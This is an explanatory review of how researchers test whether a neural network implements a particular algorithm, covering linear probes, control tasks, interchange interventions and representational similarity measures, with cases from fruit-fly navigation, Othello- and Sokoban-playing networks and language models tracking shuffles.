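# Finding the steps of an algorithm inside a neural network by matching its parts: methods, successes and failures

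## What it means to find an algorithm's steps in a network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values. Training adjusts those values until the network gives good outputs for example inputs, but the people who train it often don't know how it produces them. Sometimes they suspect that it follows a recognisable procedure, or algorithm. For example, a network that adds numbers might carry digits, as a schoolchild does. One way to check is to look inside the network for parts that perform the procedure's separate steps. Neuroscientists have long studied brains in a similar way, and philosophers have argued for decades about what finding such parts would prove.

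This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside trained neural networks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the starting picture for much of the field, in which training produces a "neural algorithm" and different parts of the network learn different steps of it. Whether this holds for a particular network has to be tested, and the results have varied a good deal.

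### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in an artificial network takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results (usually with a constant) and passes the total through a fixed function. A common function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is called the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input. The weights stay fixed once training ends, while the activations depend on the network's input.

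A layer of 100 neurons produces 100 activations for each input, and it helps to treat them as a vector, a point in a 100-dimensional space, because a piece of information may be spread across several neurons. Suppose a network receives two numbers, a and b, and one neuron has the activation a + b while another has a − b. Neither activation alone determines a or b, but half their sum is a and half their difference is b. Each number is therefore encoded along a direction in this space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. Several directions together define a subspace.

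A single neuron often responds to several kinds of feature. Sharkey and colleagues recount that early interpretability researchers, who studied neurons one at a time, kept finding such neurons, and neuroscientists have found them in animals too. So "part" has a broad meaning here. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025) count as a part anything one can define mathematically from a network's basic elements, including points, regions and directions in the space of its possible activity or the space of its possible weights.

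### An algorithm as a graph of variables

An algorithm turns inputs into outputs through intermediate steps. To compare one with a network, researchers need to write it in a form that makes the steps explicit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a rule that computes its value from certain other variables, called its parents. The model can be drawn as a graph with an arrow from each parent to its child. To run the algorithm, one sets the inputs and computes the other variables in the order the arrows give.

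*Algorithms for Neural Networks* (Morrison, 2024) gives a simple example of a network that learns to turn 1 into 4, 2 into 6, 3 into 8 and 4 into 10. The formulas 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) both fit because they are the same function, but they describe different procedures. The first doubles the input and then adds 2, so its intermediate variable is 2x, while the second adds 1 and then doubles, so its intermediate variable is x + 1.

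| Algorithm | Intermediate variable | Its value when x = 3 | Output | Output if one forces the intermediate value to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double, then add 2 | 2x | 6 | 8 | 12 |
| Add 1, then double | x + 1 | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The models are causal because each graph implies what would happen if someone changed a value halfway through the computation. The last column shows these results, which differ between the two algorithms.

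The neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis (1982) are a standard way to locate the disagreement. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to AI systems. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the same total whatever order their goods are scanned in, and arithmetic captures that expectation. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps that reach the solution or approximate it, and the implementation level concerns their physical realisation. The function 2x + 2 belongs to the computational level, the choice between doubling first and adding first belongs to the algorithmic level, and the weights and activations belong to the implementation level.

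### Why inputs and outputs cannot settle it

Cognitive scientists have often inferred algorithms from behaviour alone, and many machine-learning researchers do too. Behaviour can rule out some algorithms. For example, if a network had only memorised the four pairs in Morrison's table, a fifth input would probably reveal that. Reaction times can also help with people and animals. But no input can distinguish a network that computes 2x + 2 from one that computes 2(x + 1), because both always give the same output.

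The same problem arises when the difference between algorithms is more than trivial algebra. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), describes two machines that output zero for every number they receive. One does so immediately, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. Anyone interested in the internal process would call these different computations, but the machines' behaviour gives no grounds for doing so. Morrison and colleagues conclude that if algorithms in cognitive science rest only on inputs and outputs, they are compressed descriptions of behaviour, and a deep difference between two algorithms needn't correspond to any difference between the systems they describe.

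On the parts-based view, an algorithm is a causal model of the network, so each step should have a counterpart inside the network. According to Morrison, a network implements 2(x + 1) only if some intermediate part corresponds to x + 1, and it implements 2x + 2 only if some part corresponds to 2x.

Geiger and colleagues give a small network, with weights chosen by hand, in which the correspondence is easy to see. The algorithm takes four inputs, each 0 or 1. One intermediate variable records whether the first two inputs are equal, another records whether the last two are, and the output is 1 if the two variables agree. In the network, one neuron computes the first input minus the second, and its neighbour computes the second minus the first, both replacing negative results with zero. The two activations are equal exactly when the inputs are equal, so the pair of neurons corresponds to the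 first variable. One neuron alone isn't enough, because each is also zero in one of the cases where the inputs differ. A second pair of neurons corresponds to the second variable, and the four neurons in the next layer don't correspond to any variable in the algorithm.

Training rarely produces a network whose neurons divide neatly into groups that match an algorithm's variables. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on a task of this kind, no grouping of neurons matched the variables, and the match appeared only after they rotated the layer's space.

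### How a parts-based study proceeds

Such a study starts with candidate algorithms, preferably more than one, written out so that their intermediate variables are explicit. Starting from candidates limits what the study can find. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this approach from reverse engineering, in which researchers break a network into components, describe what each one does and then test the descriptions. Reverse engineering can find procedures that nobody had thought to propose. For example, a small network that learned modular addition (clock arithmetic) used Fourier transforms, which its investigators understood only in retrospect. Many studies mix the two approaches.

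Researchers next choose what sort of part to look for, whether single neurons, groups of neurons, subspaces or structure in the weights. They then search for it and test the match against the rival candidates. People are tempted to skimp on this test. A part that tracks 2x is poor evidence that the network doubles first if the same part tracks x + 1 equally well, and Morrison and colleagues found such parts in their own 2x + 2 networks.

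There are four main kinds of evidence, and they do not all compare the same things. Decoding compares a network's activations with a variable in the algorithm. Researchers train a probe, a small separate model, to predict the variable from the activations, and measure its accuracy. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the rest of the network uses it.

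Representational similarity analysis measures the distance between a network's responses to each pair of inputs, then compares the resulting table of distances with another system's table for the same inputs. Weight similarity compares two networks' weights after matching up their neurons, since the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Morrison and colleagues point out that when either method compares trained networks, even a clean result would only sort the networks into groups, without showing which algorithm each group runs.

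Intervention means changing something inside a network and comparing the result with what the algorithm would produce after the same change. In the pair-matching algorithm, the input 1, 1, 0, 1 gives the answer no because only the first pair matches, and 0, 1, 0, 0 gives no because only the second pair matches. If the algorithm runs on the first input but uses the other input's verdict on the second pair, both pairs count as matching and the answer becomes yes, which neither input produces by itself. If the corresponding swap of activations, called an interchange intervention, also makes the network output yes, the proposed part has passed a fairly demanding test. The test needs an algorithm with some branching. In either algorithm for 2x + 2, the intermediate value alone determines the output, so swapping in the value from x = 5 gives 12 in both.

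### Two cases from brains

The best-known success in neuroscience is explaining the fruit fly's sense of direction. To keep track of its heading in the dark, an animal has to store its current heading and add each turn to it. Theorists had long proposed that a ring attractor could store the heading. A ring attractor is a circle of neurons in which near neighbours excite one another and inhibition spreads widely, so that only one bump of activity survives. The bump's position on the circle represents the heading.

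Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, imaged such a bump in tethered flies flying in a virtual-reality arena. It followed the fly's heading relative to the scene and persisted in the dark. This evidence is correlational, roughly like what decoding provides. The team then used light to activate neurons at a different place on the ring. A new bump formed there and the old one faded. When the stimulation stopped, the new bump stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly round the ring. The slow drift was evidence against an alternative circuit in which the most active neurons simply silence the rest, because that circuit should have made the bump vanish at times and jump to distant places. Because changing these neurons' activity changed the state of the whole network, they could not merely be copying a computation done elsewhere.

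A second population of neurons performs the adding step, updating the heading that the first population stores. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, recorded from this second population, whose left and right halves respond to turns in opposite directions. These cells receive the heading signal and send it back to the ring displaced by a small angle, so the more active half moves the bump in its direction. The team also blocked the cells' output and showed that activity in the ring depends on it.

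Later work has largely confirmed this, but it raised the question of how the fly's ring attractor can work with few neurons when the textbook version has very many. Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, showed mathematically that a ring of as few as six model neurons can hold a continuous heading if its connections have exactly the right strengths, though with greater sensitivity to noise. The fly is also an unusually favourable subject because its compass neurons lie in an actual ring. Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) notes that there was then no definitive evidence of where such cells might be in rats. Morrison and colleagues list a few other successes in brains, including sound localisation in chickens and owls, citing a 2011 review by Ashida and Carr.

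### Implementation, and the trouble with loose mappings

Philosophers ask a more general version of the same question. What makes it true that a physical system performs a given computation? An early answer, often called the simple mapping account, requires only that we can pair the system's physical states with the computation's states so that the two sequences match. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) gives an example of how easily a system can meet this requirement. A rock warms in the sun through four successive temperatures. If we label the first and third 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has gone through the sequence 0101, as a NOT gate does when its output feeds back into its input. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued along these lines that every physical system implements every computation, in which case saying that a system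 implements a particular computation gives no information about it.

The usual reply adds a causal condition. The rock must go from the first temperature to the second whenever it is at the first, and in the evening it won't. Chalmers accepts this condition but shows that it isn't enough. A machine that always outputs zero would still count as implementing the prime-tester if it had a dial that stays wherever it is set and a record of its past inputs, because the record gives the machine a distinct physical state for every situation the prime-tester could be in. He therefore describes the computation's state as a list of components and requires a separate physical region for each, with the right causal dependencies among the regions. Parts-based research makes a similar assumption.

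The remedy is harder to apply to neural networks because their parts overlap. Researchers have to transform the activations before they look for the components, and they must decide which transformations to allow. Geiger and colleagues therefore define implementation relative to a permitted class of transformations. They discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, if any transformation is permitted, practically any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues accept this result for a minimal definition of implementation, but they deny that every true claim of implementation explains anything. A good one should also help predict what the network will do with untested inputs. Others want a stricter definition. In The Brains Blog's *Introductory remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, Anderson and Piccinini require a physical state to carry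 exactly as much information about the unfolding computation as the computational state it stands for, which excludes arbitrary groupings like the rock's.

In practice, most interpretability researchers allow only linear transformations, such as rotations. They reason that if a weighted sum can extract a quantity from a layer, later neurons can probably use it, because they also compute weighted sums. This rule is sensible but not always safe. Geiger and colleagues point to small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store the sequence in a clearly non-linear form.

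## Decoding intermediate values from activations

Researchers usually try decoding first because it needs only recorded activations and a probe. An accurate probe is hard to interpret, because the network may not use the decoded variable, and sometimes the probe itself has computed it.

### Training a probe

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a candidate algorithm adds the first two and then the third. The researchers freeze the network, run it on several thousand inputs and record one layer's activations each time. They run the algorithm on the same inputs and label each set of activations with the value of the algorithm's intermediate variable. For the input 1, 2, 3, the label is 1 + 2 = 3. They fit the probe to most of these labelled examples and keep the rest for testing.

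When the variable has a limited number of possible values, the usual linear probe is

p = softmax(Ah + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, A is a table with one row of weights for each possible value of the variable, and b is a list of constants. Ah + b gives each value a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Fitting adjusts A and b so that the correct values get high probabilities, without changing the network. If the variable is an ordinary number, the probe is a linear regression that predicts it as a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. Researchers then report either a correlation or R², the share of the variable's variance that the prediction explains.

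A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a probe may score quite well even if it always predicts the most common value, or if it is given only the raw input or the activations of the same network before training. Researchers usually repeat the procedure for every layer, and also for every time step if the network processes its input one item at a time. This shows where and when the variable becomes readable.

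The formula also explains why a part that tracks 2x tracks x + 1 equally well, since each is a linear function of the other. Probing can therefore help choose between two algorithms only if their variables are not linear functions of each other.

### Two strategies for nested arithmetic

*Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, 2017) is an early study of recurrent networks trained to evaluate expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)). These networks read a sequence item by item and carry a vector of activations forward. The paper describes two strategies that produce different intermediate values. The recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and stores the unfinished outer results until the bracket closes. The cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole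 expression and tracks whether to add or subtract the next number. Both give −1 in the end, but just after the 3, the recursive strategy holds −1, the value of the inner bracket, while the cumulative strategy holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6.

The network they analysed had only 15 neurons in its hidden layer and was the most accurate of 20 networks of its type. They trained linear probes to predict each strategy's intermediate result at every step. On 5,000 expressions containing nine numbers, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the cumulative strategy's values and 0.52 with the recursive strategy's. Another probe predicted whether the cumulative strategy would be adding or subtracting at each step. It was right at least 98% of the time for expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% for nine.

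This is good evidence against the recursive strategy, but the match with the cumulative one was imperfect. The probes did badly on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). These should be easy because no number follows a closing bracket, so the strategy never requires recalling an earlier sign. The decoded total also changed smoothly from step to step, whereas the strategy's total changes abruptly, and only when a number is read. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the network roughly approximates the cumulative strategy, but they did not intervene on the network.

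### The order in which values become readable

Algorithms that share some variables may compute them at different stages. If they do, probe accuracy in a network with many layers should change from layer to layer in a different pattern for each algorithm. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), for instance, infers a processing order in language models from the layers where probes for different quantities reach about 100% accuracy.

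The most careful use of this idea is by Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models. At each layer, a transformer has a vector of activations for each item in the sequence, and can combine it with the vectors of earlier items. The task was to track a row of three or five objects through a series of shuffles and give the arrangement after each one. Any shuffle can be broken down into swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. The parity of the final arrangement is easy to find by counting the odd shuffles.

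Li and colleagues described four algorithms and predicted what linear probes would find if a network used each one on a sequence of T shuffles.

| Algorithm | How it combines the shuffles | Share of arrangements readable at layer l | When parity is readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One at a time, from left to right | l/T | Along with the arrangement, if at all |
| Parallel | All together, in a fixed number of layers | All, after that number of layers | After a fixed number of layers |
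| Associative | In neighbouring groups that double in length at each layer | 2^l/T | Along with the arrangement, if at all |
| Parity-associative | Parity first, then the remaining information in doubling groups | Roughly 2^l/T | In full from an early layer |

They then trained models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sequences of 100 shuffles. In all of them, the share of arrangements that a probe could read rose roughly exponentially with depth, which is evidence against the sequential and parallel algorithms. The models fell into two types: a linear probe could read parity from fairly early layers in one type, but only from the last layer or not at all in the other. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which type a model became.

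Li and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They changed the first shuffle in a sequence, ran the model, and restored the original activations for the beginning of the sequence at one layer to see whether the original answer came back. The results agreed with the probes in every model. In the models with early parity, restoring the activations at certain layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as expected if these models use the parity-associative algorithm. These models could also track parity correctly over longer sequences than they could track the arrangement itself. Li and colleagues still describe the patterns as necessary but not sufficient conditions for each algorithm, since a procedure they didn't list might produce the same curves.

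Such curves can also mislead because a value that first becomes linearly readable at layer 6 may have been present at layer 3 in a form that a linear probe misses. A more powerful probe might detect it there, but using one introduces another problem.

### What a probe can compute for itself

The exclusive-or of two bits is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. If a layer has two neurons that just copy two input bits, x₁ and x₂, a linear probe for their exclusive-or computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answers 1 if the result is positive. The probe is right about the inputs 1, 0 and 0, 1 only if w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must be positive. It is right about 0, 0 and 1, 1 only if neither b nor w₁ + w₂ + b is positive, so their sum, which is also w₁ + w₂ + 2b, must not be positive. These requirements contradict each other, so the probe can get at most three of the four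 inputs right.

A probe with a small hidden layer avoids this problem. It can use the same pair of neurons that compared two inputs in the hand-built pair-matching network. Their activations add up to 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, so the probe scores 100% even on a layer that has computed nothing. More generally, *Excess Separability* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input, provided the activations preserve the input.

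This is the main reason to prefer linear probes, though they don't remove the problem entirely. If a third neuron, x₃, is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ equals the exclusive-or, and a linear probe can decode it perfectly. But the network may have x₃ for an unrelated reason and never compute that sum.

Linear probes can also miss information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes between information being present and being linearly readable, and describes work in which a non-linear probe recovered grammatical structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. So it would be useful to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the activations.

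### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. Their main example was reading a word's part of speech, one of 45 categories, from the activations of ELMo, a language model released in 2018. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 categories at random and used that category wherever the word appeared. Because these labels are unrelated to grammar, a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

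| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improved the probe's score on the real task by only 0.1 points, but it let the probe memorise most of the random labels. It also seems to have changed the probe's mistakes. The non-linear probe often labelled a word such as "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe did so much less often. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the non-linear probe had combined separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name, which would be a small-scale version of the exclusive-or problem.

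Selectivity can also change comparisons between layers. Linear probes for part of speech were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but their selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). One explanation is that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps a probe guess their part of speech. Small differences in accuracy between layers are therefore ambiguous evidence for the order of an algorithm's steps.

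Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which queries a language model through a prompt, scored 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By the usual measure, that would make it the least selective method in the comparison, which contradicts the paper's other results. The activations may make random labels easy to learn, in which case selectivity doesn't measure the probe alone. There is also no agreed score at which a probe becomes trustworthy.

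A control rules out only the shortcut it was designed for, so recent studies use controls for specific shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a language model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To control for this, the researchers trained other probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat these control probes by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Excess Separability* uses probes to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training. It requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences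 between the two sets of questions the probe tries to separate.

### Readable from a random network

Even a simple probe with a good control can succeed just because the network is large. A layer with random weights computes many arbitrary combinations of its inputs, and if it is wide enough, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth function of the input. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) starts from this known mathematical result. In its simulation, an untrained network about 100 neurons wide was enough for a linear probe to recover two hidden numbers almost perfectly.

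They propose also predicting the activations from the variables, which gives the share of the layer's variance that the variables explain. They applied this to DINOv3, a vision model, using drawings of people and animals whose positions they controlled. A linear probe recovered 12 position coordinates with an average R² of 0.88, but the coordinates explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. For an untrained copy of the model, R² was at most 0.66 and the explained variance was about 2%. Training evidently contributed to the results, but less than the probe's accuracy alone might suggest. They also trained a probe on drawings in one visual style and tested it on drawings in another. The average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 in the trained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the untrained one.

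The backward test is stricter than necessary for finding an algorithm's steps. A carried digit could account for a tiny part of a layer's activity and still determine the answer, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure gives too little weight to such variables. A low score shows that the layer represents many other things. The comparison with an untrained network is more useful for this purpose, and the next case depended on it.

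### The board in an Othello-playing network

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to continue lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the board or the rules. Its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games. The rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised the games.

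A natural algorithm for this task would work out the current board and then find the legal moves. Li and colleagues looked for the board in the network's activations, using probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer did far better, with an error rate as low as 1.7% in the seventh layer. The same kind of probe was still wrong about 25% of the time on the untrained network, so the probe could not have been working out the whole board from the moves by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

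That conclusion depended on the labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) relabels each tile as mine, yours or empty from the point of view of the player whose turn it is, and finds that linear probes can then read the board. This is the exclusive-or example in practice. Working out a disc's colour requires knowing both whose it is and whether the move number is odd or even. A non-linear probe can combine these two facts, which a linear probe trained on colours cannot do. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on a network with a single layer.

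According to *Excess Separability*, the consensus is that a failed probe shows only that a property isn't linearly readable at the place where researchers looked. The Othello case shows that a probe can also fail because researchers looked for the wrong version of the property.

Both teams tested whether the network uses the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe decoded a change to one tile, repeated the adjustment in the later layers, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This let them control the network's predictions. Linear probes make the edit simpler, because one can push the activations along the probe's direction, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that this also changed the network's behaviour. These experiments support the second half of the proposed algorithm, in which the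 board determines the legal moves. They provide much less evidence about how the network gets from the list of moves to the board.

### Plans in a Sokoban-playing agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to find out whether a network that plays Sokoban plans ahead. In this game, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had learned by trial and error and had no built-in model of the game. Each of its three layers kept 32 activations for every square of the grid and updated them three times before each move.

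If the agent plans, it should represent what it is going to do. The researchers therefore labelled each square with the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never", and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, or "never". Only the rest of the game reveals the correct labels. They then trained a linear probe to predict each label from the 32 activations for that square. Such a probe has just 160 adjustable values, which limits what it can compute, and it far outperformed a probe given the raw board. Probes that were also given the neighbouring squares' activations did only slightly better, so the information about each square seems to be stored in the activations for that square.

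The labels decoded across the whole board form routes from boxes to targets, and Bush and colleagues could watch these routes develop. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the decoded routes came to predict its later moves more accurately. Several routes grew at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The team compares this to a bidirectional search, although their evidence for that algorithm is mostly examples.

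Their evidence that the agent follows its plans is stronger. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent would normally take the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the third layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Vectors of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% against 31.5%.

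### Values that are present but unused

These interventions were needed because networks retain a good deal of information that their task does not require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs of past-tense sentences, so that tense could not help to distinguish one answer from another, and others on the same number of ordinary pairs. Probes then predicted the tense of new sentences almost equally well in both groups, with accuracies of 82.8% and 82.9% for one type of network, where guessing would give 50%.

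This is partly because the networks started with pretrained word representations, which already contained information about tense. When the researchers started with random word representations instead, accuracy fell to about 63% but remained similar in both groups. They also devised an artificial task of judging whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, and a probe could still detect the c from the activations well above chance. Smaller networks kept less of this irrelevant information.

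*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) constructs a network that computes an intermediate value but does not use it, so decoding the value would give a wrong picture of how the network works. The network adds three numbers, i, j and k, and has three hidden neurons. The first computes i + j, the second computes i + j + k, and the third copies k. The output weights on these neurons are 0, 1 and 0, so the output copies the second neuron, and the first neuron, which holds i + j, has no effect on it.

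A probe reads i + j perfectly from one neuron and k perfectly from another, but neither neuron affects the output. The probe results and the network's consistently correct answers are what one would expect if it added the first two numbers and then the third. Changing the first neuron's activation gives a different result from the one this algorithm predicts. For the input 1, 2, 3, that activation is 3. If one replaces it with 9, its activation for the input 4, 5, 6, the algorithm predicts an answer of 9 + 3 = 12, but the network still gives 6.

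A control task, a comparison with the raw input or a more demanding test set would not show whether the network uses a value that a probe decodes, because the probe can be accurate either way. The permutation, Othello and Sokoban studies provide some evidence of use because they all changed activations and observed the effect on the network's output. Hupkes and colleagues only decoded, so their result leaves open whether the arithmetic network used the running total that their probe could read.

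## Comparing representational geometry

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the whole geometry of a layer's responses, or how similar its activations are for different inputs, whereas a probe tests for one variable at a time. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method for neuroscience, where researchers wanted to test computational models against recordings of brain activity but struggled to match units in a model to recorded neurons. RSA avoids this problem by comparing distances between responses. Two systems that receive the same inputs have the same number of distances, even if they have different numbers of neurons.

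### From responses to a table of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares how two systems represent the same inputs. Researchers give both systems the inputs and record the responses. For each system, they calculate the distance between its responses to every pair of inputs and arrange these distances in a representational dissimilarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each input. They then correlate the two matrices, counting each pair of inputs once. A variable in an algorithm can replace the second system, in which case the distance between two inputs is the difference between the variable's values for them.

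Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the candidate variables are parity (odd or even) and size (1 and 2 are small, 3 and 4 are large). The layer has two neurons. The first neuron's activation is 0 for small inputs and 4 for large ones, and the second's is 3 for odd inputs and 0 for even ones. The responses to 1 and 4 are therefore (0, 3) and (4, 0), and the distance between them is √(4² + 3²) = 5. For each candidate variable, the distance between two inputs is 0 if the variable has the same value for both and 1 if it doesn't.

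| Pair of inputs | Distance in the layer | Distance predicted by size | Distance predicted by parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The layer's distances have a correlation of 0.87 with the size column and exactly 0 with the parity column, even though the second neuron encodes only parity and a linear probe would read it perfectly. RSA does not detect parity because the parity neuron has a smaller range and because the two candidate columns are negatively correlated, so a good match with one lowers the correlation with the other.

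Now suppose the second neuron's activations double and the next layer halves the weights it applies to them. The network's outputs stay the same, but the correlation with parity rises to 0.93 and the correlation with size falls to −0.14.

In this example, researchers could solve the problem by regressing the layer's squared distances on the size and parity distances together. Each squared distance equals 16 times the size distance plus 9 times the parity distance, so the regression would find both variables. But this works only if the researchers have thought of both.

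### Testing a hypothesis and sorting networks

Comparing a layer with the matrix that an algorithm's step predicts, as above, tests a hypothesis about the layer, but it can distinguish two candidate steps only if they predict different patterns of distance. Like a linear probe, RSA can't distinguish 2x from x + 1, because their predicted matrices are perfectly correlated.

Researchers also use RSA to compare networks with each other and group similar ones, as Morrison and colleagues did with networks trained on 2x + 2 and on images of shapes. To identify each group's algorithm, researchers also need a predicted matrix for each algorithm or a reference network whose algorithm they know.

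The best-known success of RSA concerns object recognition in the brain. In *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) compared computational models with the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system. They used 96 images, half showing animate things. They measured the distance between each pair of images as 1 minus the correlation between the responses to them, which gave 4,560 distances for each model and brain region. They concluded that a deep network trained on labelled images could account for the geometry of IT, while models trained without labels could not.

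Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Cognitive computational neuroscience*, review this study alongside later ones. Among large numbers of models, those optimised to classify objects explained IT better than others. The early layers of these networks resembled early visual cortex, and higher layers explained later stages progressively better. Nothing in the training required the layers to follow the brain's order, so this supports a hypothesis about structure. However, the hypothesis is still about what each stage represents, and two systems could arrange objects in the same way at every stage but get from one stage to the next by different steps.

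### Centred kernel alignment and Procrustes distance

Machine-learning researchers often use two related measures. For both, let X be a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same table for another layer. Researchers first subtract each column's average from its entries.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

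Here ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly a neuron in one layer varies with a neuron in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that the numerator can also be calculated from the dot products between responses to each pair of inputs. CKA is therefore closely related to RSA, but uses dot products instead of distances. It ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same geometry.

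Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of responses remain after one has been rotated, and if necessary reflected, to fit the other as closely as possible:

d² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q. The last term, ‖YᵀX‖∗, is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX, which measure how strongly the layers vary together along successive pairs of matched directions. The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of these values, so CKA gives more weight to the strongest shared directions.

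| Change to one layer | RSA with ordinary distances | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering the neurons | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Rotating or reflecting the space | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Adding the same vector to every response | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Multiplying all activations by one positive number | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it only if both layers are first scaled to the same size |
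| Stretching some directions more than others | Changes | Changes | Changes |

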